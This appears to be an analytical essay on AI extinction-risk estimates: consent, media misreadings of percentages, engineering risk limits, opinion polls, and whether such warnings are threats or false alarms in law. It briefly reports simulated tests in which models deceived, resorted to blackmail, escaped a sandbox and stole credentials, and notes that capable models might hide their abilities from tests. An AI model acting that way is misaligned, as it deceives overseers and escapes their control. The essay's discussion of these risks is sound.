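In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) compares AI development to a taxi ride. A passenger is in the back seat with their two closest relatives when a bridge ahead starts to lift. The driver suggests jumping the gap to save five minutes, at a 1% risk of a crash that kills everyone in the car, and almost anyone would refuse.

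Häggström wrote this just before OpenAI released GPT-5, and he compares the driver's choice with Altman's decision about the release. Both men hope for something good, and in both cases the worst outcome is far worse than the hoped-for outcome is good. He also names three differences:

- The passengers know that the risk is 1%, whereas nobody has a reliable figure for a new AI model.
- The driver puts four lives at risk to save five minutes. An AI company puts eight billion at risk, but it could also do far more good.
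- The driver asks his passengers, and Altman has asked few or none of the people he might kill.

Häggström thinks all three differences give Altman more reason for restraint than the driver has. He is right about permission, and probably about uncertainty too if the true risk could be much higher than the best guess, though it could also be much lower. He is less clearly right about the stakes, because the size of the benefit counts in Altman's favour. A product that saved millions of lives would justify more risk than a five-minute short cut.

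The taxi analogy also makes the danger look more immediate than it is. The driver jumps once, and the passengers know within seconds whether they will live. GPT-5 has been in use for over a year without causing human extinction, and Hubinger's estimate concerns later systems. Häggström answers that the risks add up across releases. If every release carried an independent 2% risk of extinction, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 of them.

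The website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book makes a similar comparison with bridge builders, who generally aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious structural failure over fifty years. Amodei's 10–25% is 10,000 to 25,000 times as high. If Anyone Builds It says an engineer would consider such odds of killing even one person "closer to a homicide" than to normal practice. The comparison is a fair measure of how much risk other professions accept, but engineers can learn from centuries of bridges, while Amodei was guessing about civilisational catastrophe in general.

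Häggström finds one real precedent for risking everyone. Before the first nuclear test, in July 1945, some physicists wondered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Three of them studied the question and found it very unlikely, but they wrote that further work was "highly desirable". The project's leaders went ahead without asking the public. The report is dated 1946, so its wording can't show exactly what they had read before the test.

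### Consent and the victims of stopping

The defenders' best reply is that stopping would also harm patients who would die waiting for new cures, and who haven't consented to a delay. Häggström's taxi analogy would be fairer if the taxi carried a patient who may die if she reaches the hospital five minutes late.

Häggström reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson would accept up to a 2% risk of extinction from continued AI development, because so much else threatens humanity and AI might save us from it. Aaronson calls this limit his "Faust parameter". Hubinger's estimate is more than five times as high, so an executive who shares that estimate can't use Aaronson's limit to justify continuing development.

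Delaying advanced AI to make it safer could also delay benefits that save lives. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose, for illustration, that advanced AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths. A five-year delay would lead to 30 million more deaths, equal to about 0.4% of the people now alive. If we count only people now alive, the delay is worth it if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than 0.4 percentage points. Someone who puts the risk at 10% need only believe that five more years of safety work would cut it to below 9.6%. At the superforecasters' 0.38%, even eliminating the risk would barely justify the delay.

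Critics reply that even a favourable gamble needs the consent of the people it puts at risk. A surgeon may not operate on a competent adult who refuses, however good the odds, and the taxi driver must ask even if his passenger is ill. Critics also argue that people have a stronger claim not to be killed than to be cured by dangerous means. Drug regulators act on this view when they make patients wait for trials, although some die waiting. Häggström likewise wants developers to show before release that the risk is small. He doubts that their present tests can show this, because no finite set of tests covers every use and a capable model might hide its abilities.

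The consent argument fails if it requires asking everyone, though, because that is impossible. Häggström discusses this problem, drawing on the work of the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. If each person could veto any project that put them at risk, one objector could stop a power station or an airport. It would also let one person forbid a cure that everyone else wanted. Hansson thinks that an arrangement people can't opt out of shouldn't be called informed consent.

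Häggström therefore asks for collective consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. In 2025 he thought that "we have none of this". Defenders can answer that elected governments have heard the warnings and still allow the work, which is a kind of approval. That approval is weak if voters never faced the question, and Americans, whose government has the most power over these companies, are only about 4% of the people at risk. Shareholders also stand to gain far more than most people, although extinction would kill everyone.

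The consent premise is easier to defend as the claim that nobody with the authority to accept this risk for the public has clearly done so. An executive could meet that objection without getting everyone's consent, by supporting a binding public decision and stopping if it went against him. To make that decision, voters would need to know his honest estimate.

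## How the public and the press understand the numbers

Voters can judge an executive's estimate only if they understand it roughly as the executive does, and "10%" is easy to misunderstand. Axios wrote in September 2026 that inside AI labs the figure can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while people outside increasingly hear it as a safety alarm. It compared giving such a figure to Boeing's head of safety announcing before take-off that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe.

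This comparison is fairer than most because it concerns the next generation of models, and Evan Hubinger considered the risk from existing ones low. But it still equates a researcher's uncertainty with a machine's failure rate.

### Two kinds of 10%

If a pump fails on 10% of starts, an engineer expects about ten failures in the next hundred starts, and further tests will barely change the figure. A researcher might put the risk of extinction at 10% because she sees an 80% chance that advanced AI will be easy to control, with almost no risk, and a 20% chance that it will be so hard to control that extinction is as likely as survival. Half of 20% is 10%, but a single discovery about how hard AI is to control could move her estimate close to zero or up to 50%.

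People outside the laboratories can reasonably fear the researcher's 10% as much as they would a 10% failure rate. For someone who has to board a plane once, a 10% credence that it will crash is as good a reason for fear as a 10% crash rate. The practical difference is that research might settle the researcher's question, which makes waiting more worthwhile.

Listeners misread even familiar percentages. In *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow* (2005), Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues asked pedestrians in five cities what that forecast meant. New York was the only city where most chose the meteorologists' meaning, that it rains on three in ten days like tomorrow. People in the four European cities preferred the interpretation that it would rain for 30% of the time. They didn't know what the 30% was a percentage of, which is even harder to know for an extinction estimate because there are no similar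 cases to count.

Words are no clearer than numbers. In 1951 the intelligence analyst Sherman Kent and his colleagues agreed to call an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". When Kent later asked his colleagues what odds they had in mind, their answers ran from 20% to 80%, as he recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964).

In October 2026, former insiders told New York City Council members that humanity was "more likely than not" to lose control of AI, while OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google couldn't say how big the risk was (Gioino, 2026, *It’s ‘more likely than not’ humanity loses control*). "More likely than not" means a probability above 50%, but a council member could easily have taken "lose control" to mean that everyone dies.

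A precise number can mislead too. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* lists an estimate of 99.99% from the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy. The last digit is meaningful only if he can distinguish 99.99% from 99.9%, a tenfold difference in humanity's chance of survival.

### From "really badly" to extinction

The meaning of Dario Amodei's 25% changed as people repeated the figure. Axios published the first report of the interview on 17 September 2025. It correctly quoted his phrase "really, really badly", but explained p(doom) as the probability that things go wrong with AI, "specifically that it destroys humanity". Readers could easily think he had estimated the chance of that outcome. That reading has some basis, because he was answering a question about p(doom), but he had objected to the term and chosen vaguer words.

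The interview also covered nearer dangers, and the next day Axios' *Washington's next big debate* (2025) treated it as a story about jobs. The headline of Windows Central's *Anthropic CEO warns of a 25% chance* attaches the figure to job losses and security risks, while the text calls it a 25% chance of "AI dooming us all". The headline is wrong about jobs, because Amodei had made a separate forecast about job losses in May.

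TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* describes the outcome as a "society-ending disaster". It takes Amodei to mean a range of dangers, including threats to societal systems, badly misused AI and existential risks. That is probably close to his meaning, though the list is the reporter's. The article compares the risk to a car with a one-in-four chance of exploding every time it is started. A driver would have about a 6% chance of surviving ten starts, whereas Amodei gave a single figure for the whole future.

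In February 2026 the computer scientist Stuart Russell told an audience in New Delhi that the creators of AI say they are building something that will "kill every single person on Earth with a 25% probability", according to Mint's *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of catastrophic risks at New Delhi summit* (2026). He didn't say which creators he meant. Two months earlier he had credited a 25% estimate to the economist Daron Acemoglu, but Acemoglu doesn't build AI, so Russell most likely meant Amodei, who had not said that everyone would die.

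Not every report made this change. In September 2026 Axios gave Amodei's range as 10–25% for "a catastrophic outcome", though under a title about how AI could kill us all. Chivers quoted Paul Christiano's warning that "most people could die" under a headline about human extinction. Fortune (2026) followed Hubinger's estimate with a 2022 survey in which researchers also gave 10%. The survey figure covered "similarly severe outcomes" as well as extinction, and the question had no ten-year limit, so the two figures agree less than they appear to.

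Reporters need a short name for the bad outcome, and "extinction" is shorter and more vivid than "permanent loss of control or something equally bad". A speaker can make reporters less likely to confuse the two by stating the outcome and the date along with the number. Hubinger did this, and ZMINA's *Anthropic researcher puts risk of AI wiping out humanity at over 10%* (2026), which relays the BBC's report, included all three.

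### Aircraft, reactors and Russell's testimony

Russell has compared the estimates, including under oath, with the risks that engineers tolerate. On 2 December 2025 he gave a deposition, which is sworn testimony taken before trial, as an expert for Elon Musk, who was suing Sam Altman and OpenAI over the company's conversion to a for-profit business. The deposition became public during the trial in 2026. PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI* reports that when Russell was asked whether there was a scientifically reliable way to put a percentage on the risk of extinction, he said he couldn't tell where the widely quoted estimates came from. He later called the task very difficult, partly because "we don't understand how these systems work".

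Russell proposed a limit of about 1 in 100 million per year, a risk he thought the human race would accept and one comparable with background dangers such as asteroids. He said nothing in the estimates from executives and other experts gave any reason to believe that AI was close to being that safe.

On 30 April 2026 the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, kept this argument from the jury by barring Russell from discussing extinction or catastrophe at trial. NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026) reports that she did so because the case concerned a charitable trust, not AI safety. OpenAI had tried to exclude Russell as a "prominent AI doomer", although Altman had signed the same 2023 statement on extinction as him, as The Decoder's *OpenAI calls Stuart Russell a "doomer" in court* points out.

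eWeek's *Stuart Russell’s 'Tension' Warning Shows the Gap in Musk’s OpenAI Case* (2026) dates his appearance before the jury to 4 May. He spoke there about discrimination, lost jobs and misinformation, and said that the "winner take all" contest over AI itself threatens humanity, according to SecurityWeek's *Worries About AI’s Risks to Humanity Loom Over the Trial*. Musk's side retained him at $5,000 an hour. That is a reason to check his arithmetic, though he had warned about extinction long before the trial.

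In June 2025, Axios asked whether readers would get on a plane with a 1 in 10 or 1 in 5 chance of disaster. The question treats a risk spread over many years as the risk of a single flight. At a constant annual rate, Hubinger's minimum of 10% over ten years is 1 − 0.9^(1/10), or about 1.05% per year. The table compares this annual risk with some engineering limits and with Russell's proposal.

| Limit | Event | Source of the limit | How many times higher 10% in ten years is |
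|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year | Damage to a reactor's core | Benchmark of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission | About 100 |
| 1 in 10 million per year | Failure of a nuclear plant in Europe | Russell, in Mint | About 100,000 |
| 1 in 1 billion per flight hour, for each kind of failure | Loss of an airliner | US and European certification guidance | About 1,200, hour for hour |
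| 1 in 100 million per year | Human extinction | Russell, in PC Gamer | About 1 million |

The two reactor limits differ by a factor of 1,000, presumably because Russell had a much worse accident in mind than core damage. Both apply to individual plants, whereas Hubinger's estimate covers all AI systems together. About 400 reactors operate worldwide, so an annual limit of 1 in 10,000 for each would allow about one damaged core every 25 years. A limit for all AI systems could therefore be looser than the limit for one plant if the harms were equal. But a damaged core may kill nobody, and an airliner carries a few hundred people, so a limit for extinction should be far stricter than the limit for either.

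Russell compared a total risk with a yearly one when he said in New Delhi that the industry was "off by a factor of 10 to 50 million". He had just cited company estimates of 10–20%, engineers' private estimates of 60–70% and the European reactor limit of 1 in 10 million per year. Dividing those estimates by that limit gives 1 to 7 million. His factor fits better with his limit of 1 in 100 million per year, but if a 10% risk is spread over ten years, the gap with that limit shrinks to a factor of about 1 million.

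The gap is still enormous even if one rejects the executives' figures. The superforecasters' 0.38% by 2100 is roughly 1 in 20,000 per year, about 5,000 times Russell's limit. Of the estimates gathered so far, only those around the public's 1 in 30 million would meet that limit.

These ratios are based on judgment, although they look like measurements. Reactor engineers multiply the probabilities of successive failures much as Joseph Carlsmith did, but they have records of how often pumps and valves fail. Aircraft makers test parts until they break and can study decades of accidents. Nobody has comparable data on superintelligence, so the ratio of 1 million is a researcher's guess divided by Russell's opinion of how much risk humanity would accept.

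Russell has a better argument that needs no percentage. In NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*, he says that nobody may sell an aeroplane and put passengers in it until it meets safety requirements, and he wants the same barrier for AI. The maker would have to show that the risk is low, as Olle Häggström also proposes. No developer could now demonstrate a risk of 1 in 100 million per year for a system that doesn't yet exist, so Russell's rule would stop such systems until the science improved. He would probably accept that, but Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would not.

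### What the polls measure

Several national polls have asked Americans about AI and the end of humanity. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports one that YouGov ran for Yahoo News, and Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) presents one for the magazine The Argument. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) covers a Politico poll by the firm Public First. The latest appears to be Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). This report takes that poll's sample size and dates from *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI’s Potential Threat to Humanity* by Al-Ahed News, a partisan outlet.

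| Poll | Dates | Sample | Question, in paraphrase | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov for Yahoo News | October 2025 | 1,770 adults | How likely is AI to destroy humanity? | 53% somewhat or very likely |
| The Argument | 29 May–3 June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | Is humanity likely to go extinct because of AI? | 27% likely |
| Public First for Politico | 13–15 September 2026 | 2,064 adults, online | How great is the risk that AI destroys humanity? | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
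| Quinnipiac University | 24–27 September 2026 | 1,202 adults | How concerned are you that future AI could threaten human survival? | 38% very, 35% somewhat |

The fall from 53% to 27% and the rise to 73% don't show that opinion swung wildly, because "destroy humanity" can include a collapse that leaves survivors, and people can be concerned about something they think unlikely. The 63% in the Politico poll who saw at least a "moderate" risk can't be compared with an executive's 10% estimate. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% might reasonably call that risk moderate or significant.

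The 17% who chose "almost certain" are more pessimistic than nearly every company leader and most AI researchers. Some may have picked the harshest answer without estimating a probability. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* treats the poll as a reminder of how strong negative opinion of AI is, which seems safer than reading it as a forecast.

These polls can't show how much the September warnings raised concern, because none of the pollsters asked the same question about survival before and after. In October 2025, eleven months before Jacob Coxon resigned, a majority already thought AI was likely to destroy humanity. Quinnipiac did repeat a broader question, and 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. The warnings may have made people more afraid of extinction without changing what they expected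 from AI day to day.

Fear of extinction also does little to make AI a political priority. In The Argument's poll, only 6% of voters named AI among their two most important issues. While 27% of voters thought extinction likely, 25% thought so but left AI off their list. This means about 7% of those who thought extinction likely named AI, compared with about 5% of everyone else, and rounding could account for the difference.

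Many people support restrictions when a pollster asks about them. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% wanted companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, 47% wanted AI companies to slow down, and 30% wanted them to stop until someone could evaluate the safety of powerful systems. A politician who saw only these answers would overestimate how many votes the issue could change.

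### Present harms and trust

Ryan Calo complains that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this idea in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three online experiments with 10,800 participants, they showed people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which concerned them much more.

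This is good evidence against Calo's claim as it applies to ordinary readers. It is weaker evidence about legislators and editors, who have limited time and may drop one subject to deal with another. Reading headlines in a survey is also much milder than being exposed to the publicity of September 2026.

The polls taken after that publicity still fit the experimental results. Quinnipiac found that 52% worried more about people using AI to harm humanity and 33% more about AI agents acting on their own. A YouGov poll of 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September, reported in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, also found more worry about misuse by people. Coxon and Hubinger had warned mainly about AI itself, so the public had not simply adopted their view of the danger.

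In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and only 3% had a lot. Since 73% were concerned about human survival, at least 47% were both concerned and distrustful. Some may distrust the executives because they think the warnings are exaggerated, and others because the executives admit the danger and keep building AI. An experiment could help separate these reasons by giving two similar groups the same warning, with one group hearing it from a chief executive and the other from a scientist with no stake in the company.

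## Whether the statements are threats or false alarms in law

Frightening people is not in itself a crime in the United States, however many people hear the statement. To charge someone over an extinction estimate, a prosecutor would have to show that the statement belongs to one of the few kinds of speech the First Amendment doesn't protect, and that it meets every element of a particular offence. Evan Hubinger's estimate of "more than 10%" meets neither condition. An AI executive could make a statement that met both, but it would have to be very different from Hubinger's post.

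### True threats

Critics who call the estimates threats in law would have to show that they are what US courts call true threats. *Watts v. United States* (1969) concerned an 18-year-old who told a discussion group at a Washington rally that he would refuse the draft. If the army ever made him carry a rifle, he said, "the first man I want to get in my sights is L. B. J." A jury convicted him of threatening President Lyndon Johnson, but the U.S. Supreme Court ordered his acquittal because it took the remark as crude political hyperbole. He had made it in a political debate, the audience had laughed, and it was conditional on his joining the army, which he had vowed not to do.

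Hubinger couldn't rely on most of that, because he wrote that he "earnestly" believed AI could kill everyone. His defence is that he never said he would hurt anybody.

People have been prosecuted for predictions. In Watts, Justice William Douglas recalled that the English Crown indicted Thomas Burdet in 1477 for "compassing and imagining" the death of Edward IV, after Burdet predicted that the king would soon die. Douglas cited the case as an example of the suppression of speech that the US Constitution had outlawed.

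In *Virginia v. Black* (2003), a case about cross burning, U.S. Supreme Court Justice Sandra Day O'Connor defined a true threat as a statement meant to seriously express an intent to commit unlawful violence against a particular person or group. The speaker need not plan to carry out the violence, because the rule also protects people from the fear of it. The Court threw out one man's conviction because the judge had let the jury infer an intent to intimidate from the burning cross alone. Executives' extinction estimates are a much weaker basis for that inference because they have no comparable history of being used to terrorize people.

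The current rule comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023). Billy Counterman sent hundreds of Facebook messages to a singer he had never met, opening a new account whenever she blocked him. Colorado's courts upheld his conviction because a reasonable person would have found the messages threatening. The Supreme Court vacated that judgment and held that the state must also prove a defendant "consciously disregarded a substantial risk that his communications would be viewed as threatening violence".

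One of Counterman's messages was "Staying in cyber life is going to kill you." It is phrased as a prediction, like Hubinger's sentence, and doesn't mention anything Counterman himself would do. It was menacing because other messages suggested that he was watching the recipient. A court would read Hubinger's sentence in context too. He was responding to a colleague who had resigned over safety, and he went on to admit that Anthropic had no plan to align superintelligence. Readers could infer that he was worried, but not that he meant to harm them.

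Recklessness in Counterman concerns how listeners will take the speaker's words, but critics who call AI companies reckless mean that the companies ignore the danger of what they are building. An executive could be reckless in that second sense without having threatened anyone.

The opinions on FindLaw show that the justices disagreed about what state of mind a speaker must have to be punished for a threat. Sonia Sotomayor, joined in part by Neil Gorsuch, thought recklessness was too low a standard for threats in general and worried that a teenager could go to prison for repeating violent lyrics. Amy Coney Barrett and Clarence Thomas dissented because they thought it was enough that a reasonable listener would understand the statement as a threat. Hubinger's statement would not meet even the dissenters' standard, since a reasonable listener would not think he was announcing an attack.

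### Hubinger's sentence and a real threat

Anthropic is based in San Francisco, so California's law is the natural one to test. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 352* (2025) contains the current text of the criminal-threats offence, section 422 of the Penal Code. Courts divide it into five elements, following the California Supreme Court's *People v. Toledo* (2001):

1. The speaker wilfully threatens a crime that will kill or seriously injure someone else.
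2. He specifically intends his listener to take the words as a threat, whether or not he means to carry it out.
3. The threat is so "unequivocal, unconditional, immediate, and specific" that it conveys a serious purpose and an immediate prospect of execution.
4. It puts the person threatened in sustained fear for their own safety or their immediate family's.
5. That fear is reasonable.

Some other states have an offence called making terroristic threats. New Jersey's, in the New Jersey Revised Statutes' *Terroristic threats* (2024), is easier to commit. It covers threats to commit any crime of violence, and one version doesn't require the threat to be immediate. The speaker must either intend to cause terror or serious public inconvenience, or recklessly disregard the risk of causing either. In New Jersey Courts' *State v. Calvin Fair* (2024), the state's Supreme Court held that prosecutors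 relying on recklessness must also show that a reasonable person in the victim's position would have seen the statement as a threat of violence.

The table compares Hubinger's sentence with an imaginary one that a company might send to a named official.

| Element | Hubinger: AI could kill all humans, more than 10% within the next decade | "Give us what we ask or our system will kill you" |
|---|---|---|
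| Speaker threatens to commit a violent crime (both states) | Missing. He names no crime that he or anyone else intends | Present if the speaker claims to control the system |
| Intent that the listener take it as a threat (California) | No sign of it. He was agreeing with a warning | The demand is strong evidence of it |
| Purpose to terrorise, or recklessness about terror or serious inconvenience (New Jersey) | No sign of purpose. Recklessness about alarming people is arguable | Present |
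| Unequivocal and unconditional (California) | Missing. He leaves a large chance that nobody dies and declares no purpose | "Will" is unequivocal, and the condition may not save the speaker |
| Immediate and specific (California) | Missing. The period is ten years, with no method or victim singled out | Depends on when and how the official expects the system to act |
| Sustained and reasonable fear (California) | Some readers may have felt it, but not because he threatened them | Present if the official reasonably believes the claim |

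Hubinger's estimate is not a threat, mainly because he does not say that he will commit a crime. The size of the percentage hardly matters. A man who tells his neighbour that there is a 10% chance he will shoot her tonight may well have made a true threat, even though he will probably not shoot. Hubinger would not have made a threat even if he had written 90%.

A threat can meet California's third element even if it is conditional or would be carried out later. According to Shouse Law, a law firm, courts have held that conditional threats count "if their context reasonably conveys to the victim that they are intended". The firm adds that a demand backed by a threat may also be extortion. A court ruling reproduced by the legal research service Alexi defines "immediate" by how serious and imminent the victim considers the prospect of the threat being carried out, so "I will kill you when I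 get out of jail" can qualify. Hubinger did not threaten anyone, but if he had, his ten-year timeframe would not automatically keep the threat from qualifying.

The imaginary speaker also couldn't escape liability by blaming the machine. Someone who deliberately kills with a system under his control commits the crime himself, as he would if he used a trained dog. A bluff might also count as a threat. In FindLaw's example, threatening to blow up a school unless a teacher complies can be a crime even if the speaker has no access to explosives. The official's fear would still have to be reasonable, which would be hard to show if she knew that the company's only product was a tool for drafting emails.

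A threat to drop a company's safeguards unless Congress passes a bill falls between the two in the table. It is coercive, but it may not be a criminal threat in California, because removing safeguards is not obviously a crime that will result in death. It would be much closer to a criminal threat if the speaker knew that only the safeguards stopped the system from killing people.

Recent changes to California's law would affect the imaginary speaker but not Hubinger. Since January 2026, a judge can treat it as an aggravating factor if the speaker knew his target was a state legislator, another senior state official or a judge. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 19* (2025) also created an offence, section 422.3, for threats against people at locations such as schools and places of worship. The offence still requires an unequivocal, unconditional, immediate and specific threat.

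A terrorism charge, which one anonymous commenter thought the developers deserved, runs into the same difficulty. New Jersey's version, as reproduced by the state's courts, covers people who threaten to commit certain listed crimes to terrorise five or more people or influence government policy. Executives plainly want to influence policy, but a prosecutor would still have to identify the crime they threatened to commit.

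### False alarms

False alarm offences don't require a threat, so they are more relevant to the suspicion that the estimates are marketing. The American Law Institute first adopted its *Model Penal Code* (1985) in 1962 as a template for state legislatures. Under section 250.3, it is a misdemeanour to circulate a warning of an impending bombing, crime or catastrophe while knowing that the warning is false or baseless and that it is likely to cause an evacuation, public inconvenience or alarm.

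State versions differ in detail. New Jersey Courts' *False Public Alarms* (1988), a set of jury instructions, adds fires, explosions and emergencies to the list. Under New York Penal Law's *Falsely reporting an incident in the third degree*, public alarm need only be "not unlikely". According to UTSA's *Making a False Alarm or Report*, a university summary, Texas law covers reports of a "future" emergency, which need not be impending. But the report must be one that would ordinarily bring out the emergency services, put someone in fear of imminent serious injury or interrupt the use of a building or vehicle. All three states require the speaker to know that the report is false or baseless.

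Hubinger's post meets part of the New Jersey definition. Extinction is a catastrophe, and the post was likely to alarm people, but it is doubtful whether something that may happen within ten years is "impending". The charge would almost certainly fail on the requirement that he knew the warning was false, because he wrote that he believed what he was saying, and his job makes that easy to accept.

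A prosecutor has slightly more scope to argue that a warning is "baseless" than that it is "false". Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind says that any figure from her would be a guess, and Geoffrey Hinton says nobody knows how to estimate the risk. A speaker might therefore know that his percentage has no proper basis. But the offence concerns the warning, which can have good grounds even when the percentage attached to it is a guess. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* describes experiments at Anthropic in which models behaved deceptively or resorted to blackmail in simulations. In another, a model broke out of a simulated sandbox, stole credentials and attacked infrastructure. These controlled tests give a researcher some basis for worrying about more capable systems, though they don't show that AI will kill anyone.

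If the imaginary company published its demand but had no such system, it could be guilty of a false alarm as well as a threat, because it would be circulating a warning of a crime that it knew would not happen.

The offence also covers false warnings but not false reassurance. If Jensen Huang privately feared extinction but told the public that the risk was zero, his statement might matter to investors or regulators, but it could not be a false alarm.

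### Incitement

One could also argue that the warnings provoke violence, such as the attack on Sam Altman's home for which prosecutors charged a man. In Brandenburg v. Ohio (1969), the Supreme Court overturned a Ku Klux Klan leader's conviction and held that a state may punish someone for advocating lawbreaking only if the speech is directed at producing imminent lawless action and is likely to produce it. According to the FindLaw text of Counterman, the speaker must also intend the disorder, and this limit applies to civil claims as well as prosecutions.

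Hubinger did not urge anyone to break the law, so his post would not be incitement even if a reader responded to it with violence. The imaginary demand isn't incitement either, because it is meant to make the official comply. A speaker would come much closer to incitement if he told an angry crowd outside a data centre that the machines inside would kill their children unless the crowd burned the building down that night.

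The Supreme Court sets a higher standard for incitement than for threats because political advocacy can come very close to incitement. The higher standard matters for warnings about AI because people who believe them have an obvious reason to demand drastic action. A speaker who calls for a permanent ban on superintelligence, or says that the companies' conduct is monstrous, does not lose First Amendment protection merely because a listener might go further.

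### Opinions, predictions and lies

Even if an executive didn't believe his own estimate, that alone would not make it punishable. In United States v. Alvarez (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law against lying about military medals, in the case of a California water board member who had falsely claimed to hold the Medal of Honor. Six justices agreed on the result but not on the reasons. Four of them held that falsity by itself doesn't remove constitutional protection, and distinguished the medals law from laws against fraud, perjury and lies to officials.

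Justice Stephen Breyer, joined by Elena Kagan, would have given the government somewhat more power to punish lies. He accepted laws against false claims of terrorist attacks or catastrophes, but noted that they require public harm to be foreseeable or the lie to be very likely to cause it. After Alvarez, the government can therefore probably still use false-alarm laws to punish someone who phones in a fake bomb warning. Applying those laws to a forecast about the next ten years would be much more doubtful, because the public has time to hear other experts disagree.

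In Counterman, the U.S. Supreme Court quoted Breyer on a related worry, that an honest speaker may keep quiet for fear of accidentally breaking the law. Requiring proof of a guilty state of mind gives "breathing room" to speakers who need it, such as an AI researcher who isn't sure whether an estimate of 10% is too high.

Calling a statement an opinion does not always protect the speaker from liability. In the defamation case Milkovich v. Lorain Journal Co. (1990), the Supreme Court refused to create a separate exemption for opinions, because "in my opinion he is a liar" can imply false facts. But a statement about a public matter must be provably false before a speaker is liable for defamation, and nobody can prove that a 10% chance of extinction by 2036 was too high, even if humanity survives to that year.

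Hubinger's post contains at least two claims that an outsider could check, namely that he personally holds this view and that Anthropic has no plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. Private messages in which he put the risk at one in a million would disprove the first. The lie would still have to fall under an offence or civil wrong, but a court could no longer dismiss the case on the ground that a prediction can't be false.

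### Talking to legislators

The First Amendment also protects the right to petition the government, which gives executives who ask for laws a second defense. In Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight (1961), railway companies ran a deceptive publicity campaign for laws that would hurt the trucking industry. The Supreme Court held that the companies had not broken antitrust law, even though they wanted to damage competitors. Lower courts have since extended this protection to many other civil claims.

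If Dario Amodei wanted safety rules partly because they would burden rivals, as Nvidia's spokesperson alleged, that motive would not make his lobbying unlawful. The legal protection for lobbying covers real attempts to obtain a law, including appeals to the public. It doesn't cover a sham, in which a company uses the process itself to harass a competitor and doesn't care about the result.

However, an executive who knowingly gives a committee false testimony under oath may commit perjury, and a separate federal law covers some deliberate lies to Congress even without an oath. In McDonald v. Smith (1985), the Supreme Court refused to give absolute immunity to a man accused of libelling a candidate for public office in letters to President Reagan. An honest answer to "what is your p(doom)?" would be safe under all these rules, even if it later looked wrong. A true threat would be punishable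 even if the speaker made it while asking for a law.

### The best case for liability

A prosecutor who wanted to call Hubinger's post a threat would first argue that readers learned from it that his company is working towards a technology that may kill them, has no plan to control it and is carrying on. Under Counterman, whether a statement is a threat depends on what it conveys to the listener, and it is enough that the speaker was reckless about that meaning. Under Black, the speaker doesn't need to plan to carry out the threat. New Jersey's broader offence doesn't require the threatened harm to be immediate. Everyone alive could be the "group" that the speaker has in mind.

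This is the best argument that the statements are threats, but it fails because every version of the rule requires the speaker to convey an intention to commit violence. Hubinger described a disaster that his team is trying to prevent. He is like the landlord who tells his tenants about the leaking tank but demands nothing from them. For the argument to succeed, an AI executive would have to claim control over a system that could kill and tell identifiable people that he would use it against them.

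The facts would have to change less for the false-alarm theory to apply. An executive might, for example, announce a 25% chance that AI will kill everyone within a month, while his emails show that he thinks the risk is negligible and wants to frighten a legislature into acting before a vote. He would then be warning of an impending catastrophe, the warning would be likely to cause alarm, and he would know it was baseless. He could argue that he was petitioning the government, but after McDonald he couldn't count on that to excuse a deliberate lie.

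The short deadline is as important as the emails, because it is much easier to show that someone knew AI would not kill everyone by next Friday than within ten years. With a ten-year deadline, a jury would have to decide whether there was any reasonable basis for fear about technology that doesn't exist yet, and defence lawyers could call Hinton and dozens of other scientists to say that there was.

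A private claimant would face similar obstacles. The civil wrong of assault normally requires fear of an imminent attack. A claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress requires outrageous conduct. In Snyder v. Phelps (2011), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment barred damages for deeply hurtful picketing near a soldier's funeral because the picketing concerned public issues, and the future of humanity is at least as public an issue.

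It is uncertain whether any prosecutor or claimant has tried to argue that an extinction estimate is a threat or false alarm, since filings in local courts can go unreported. The November 2026 lawsuit quotes such warnings as evidence of what a company knew, and they need not be unlawful to serve that purpose.

### England

English law has no equivalent of the First Amendment, so courts apply the right to free expression in Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which allows restrictions that are lawful, necessary and proportionate. The Offences against the Person Act 1861 makes it a crime to threaten to kill someone, intending the listener to fear that the speaker or others will carry out the threat. The Online Safety Act 2023 added an offence of sending a message that conveys a threat of death or serious harm, for which recklessness about causing that fear is enough.

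Hubinger would be safe under both for the same reason as in California. An executive who invented a high estimate to terrify people could be at more risk in England than in New Jersey. Section 179 of the 2023 Act makes it an offence to send a message containing information that the sender knows to be false, if he intends it to cause "non-trivial psychological or physical harm" to a likely audience and has no reasonable excuse. The message need not warn of an impending catastrophe. But prosecutors would have to prove that the executive intended such harm, and showing that the estimate was baseless would not be enough.

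## Whether a warning of extinction can be negligent

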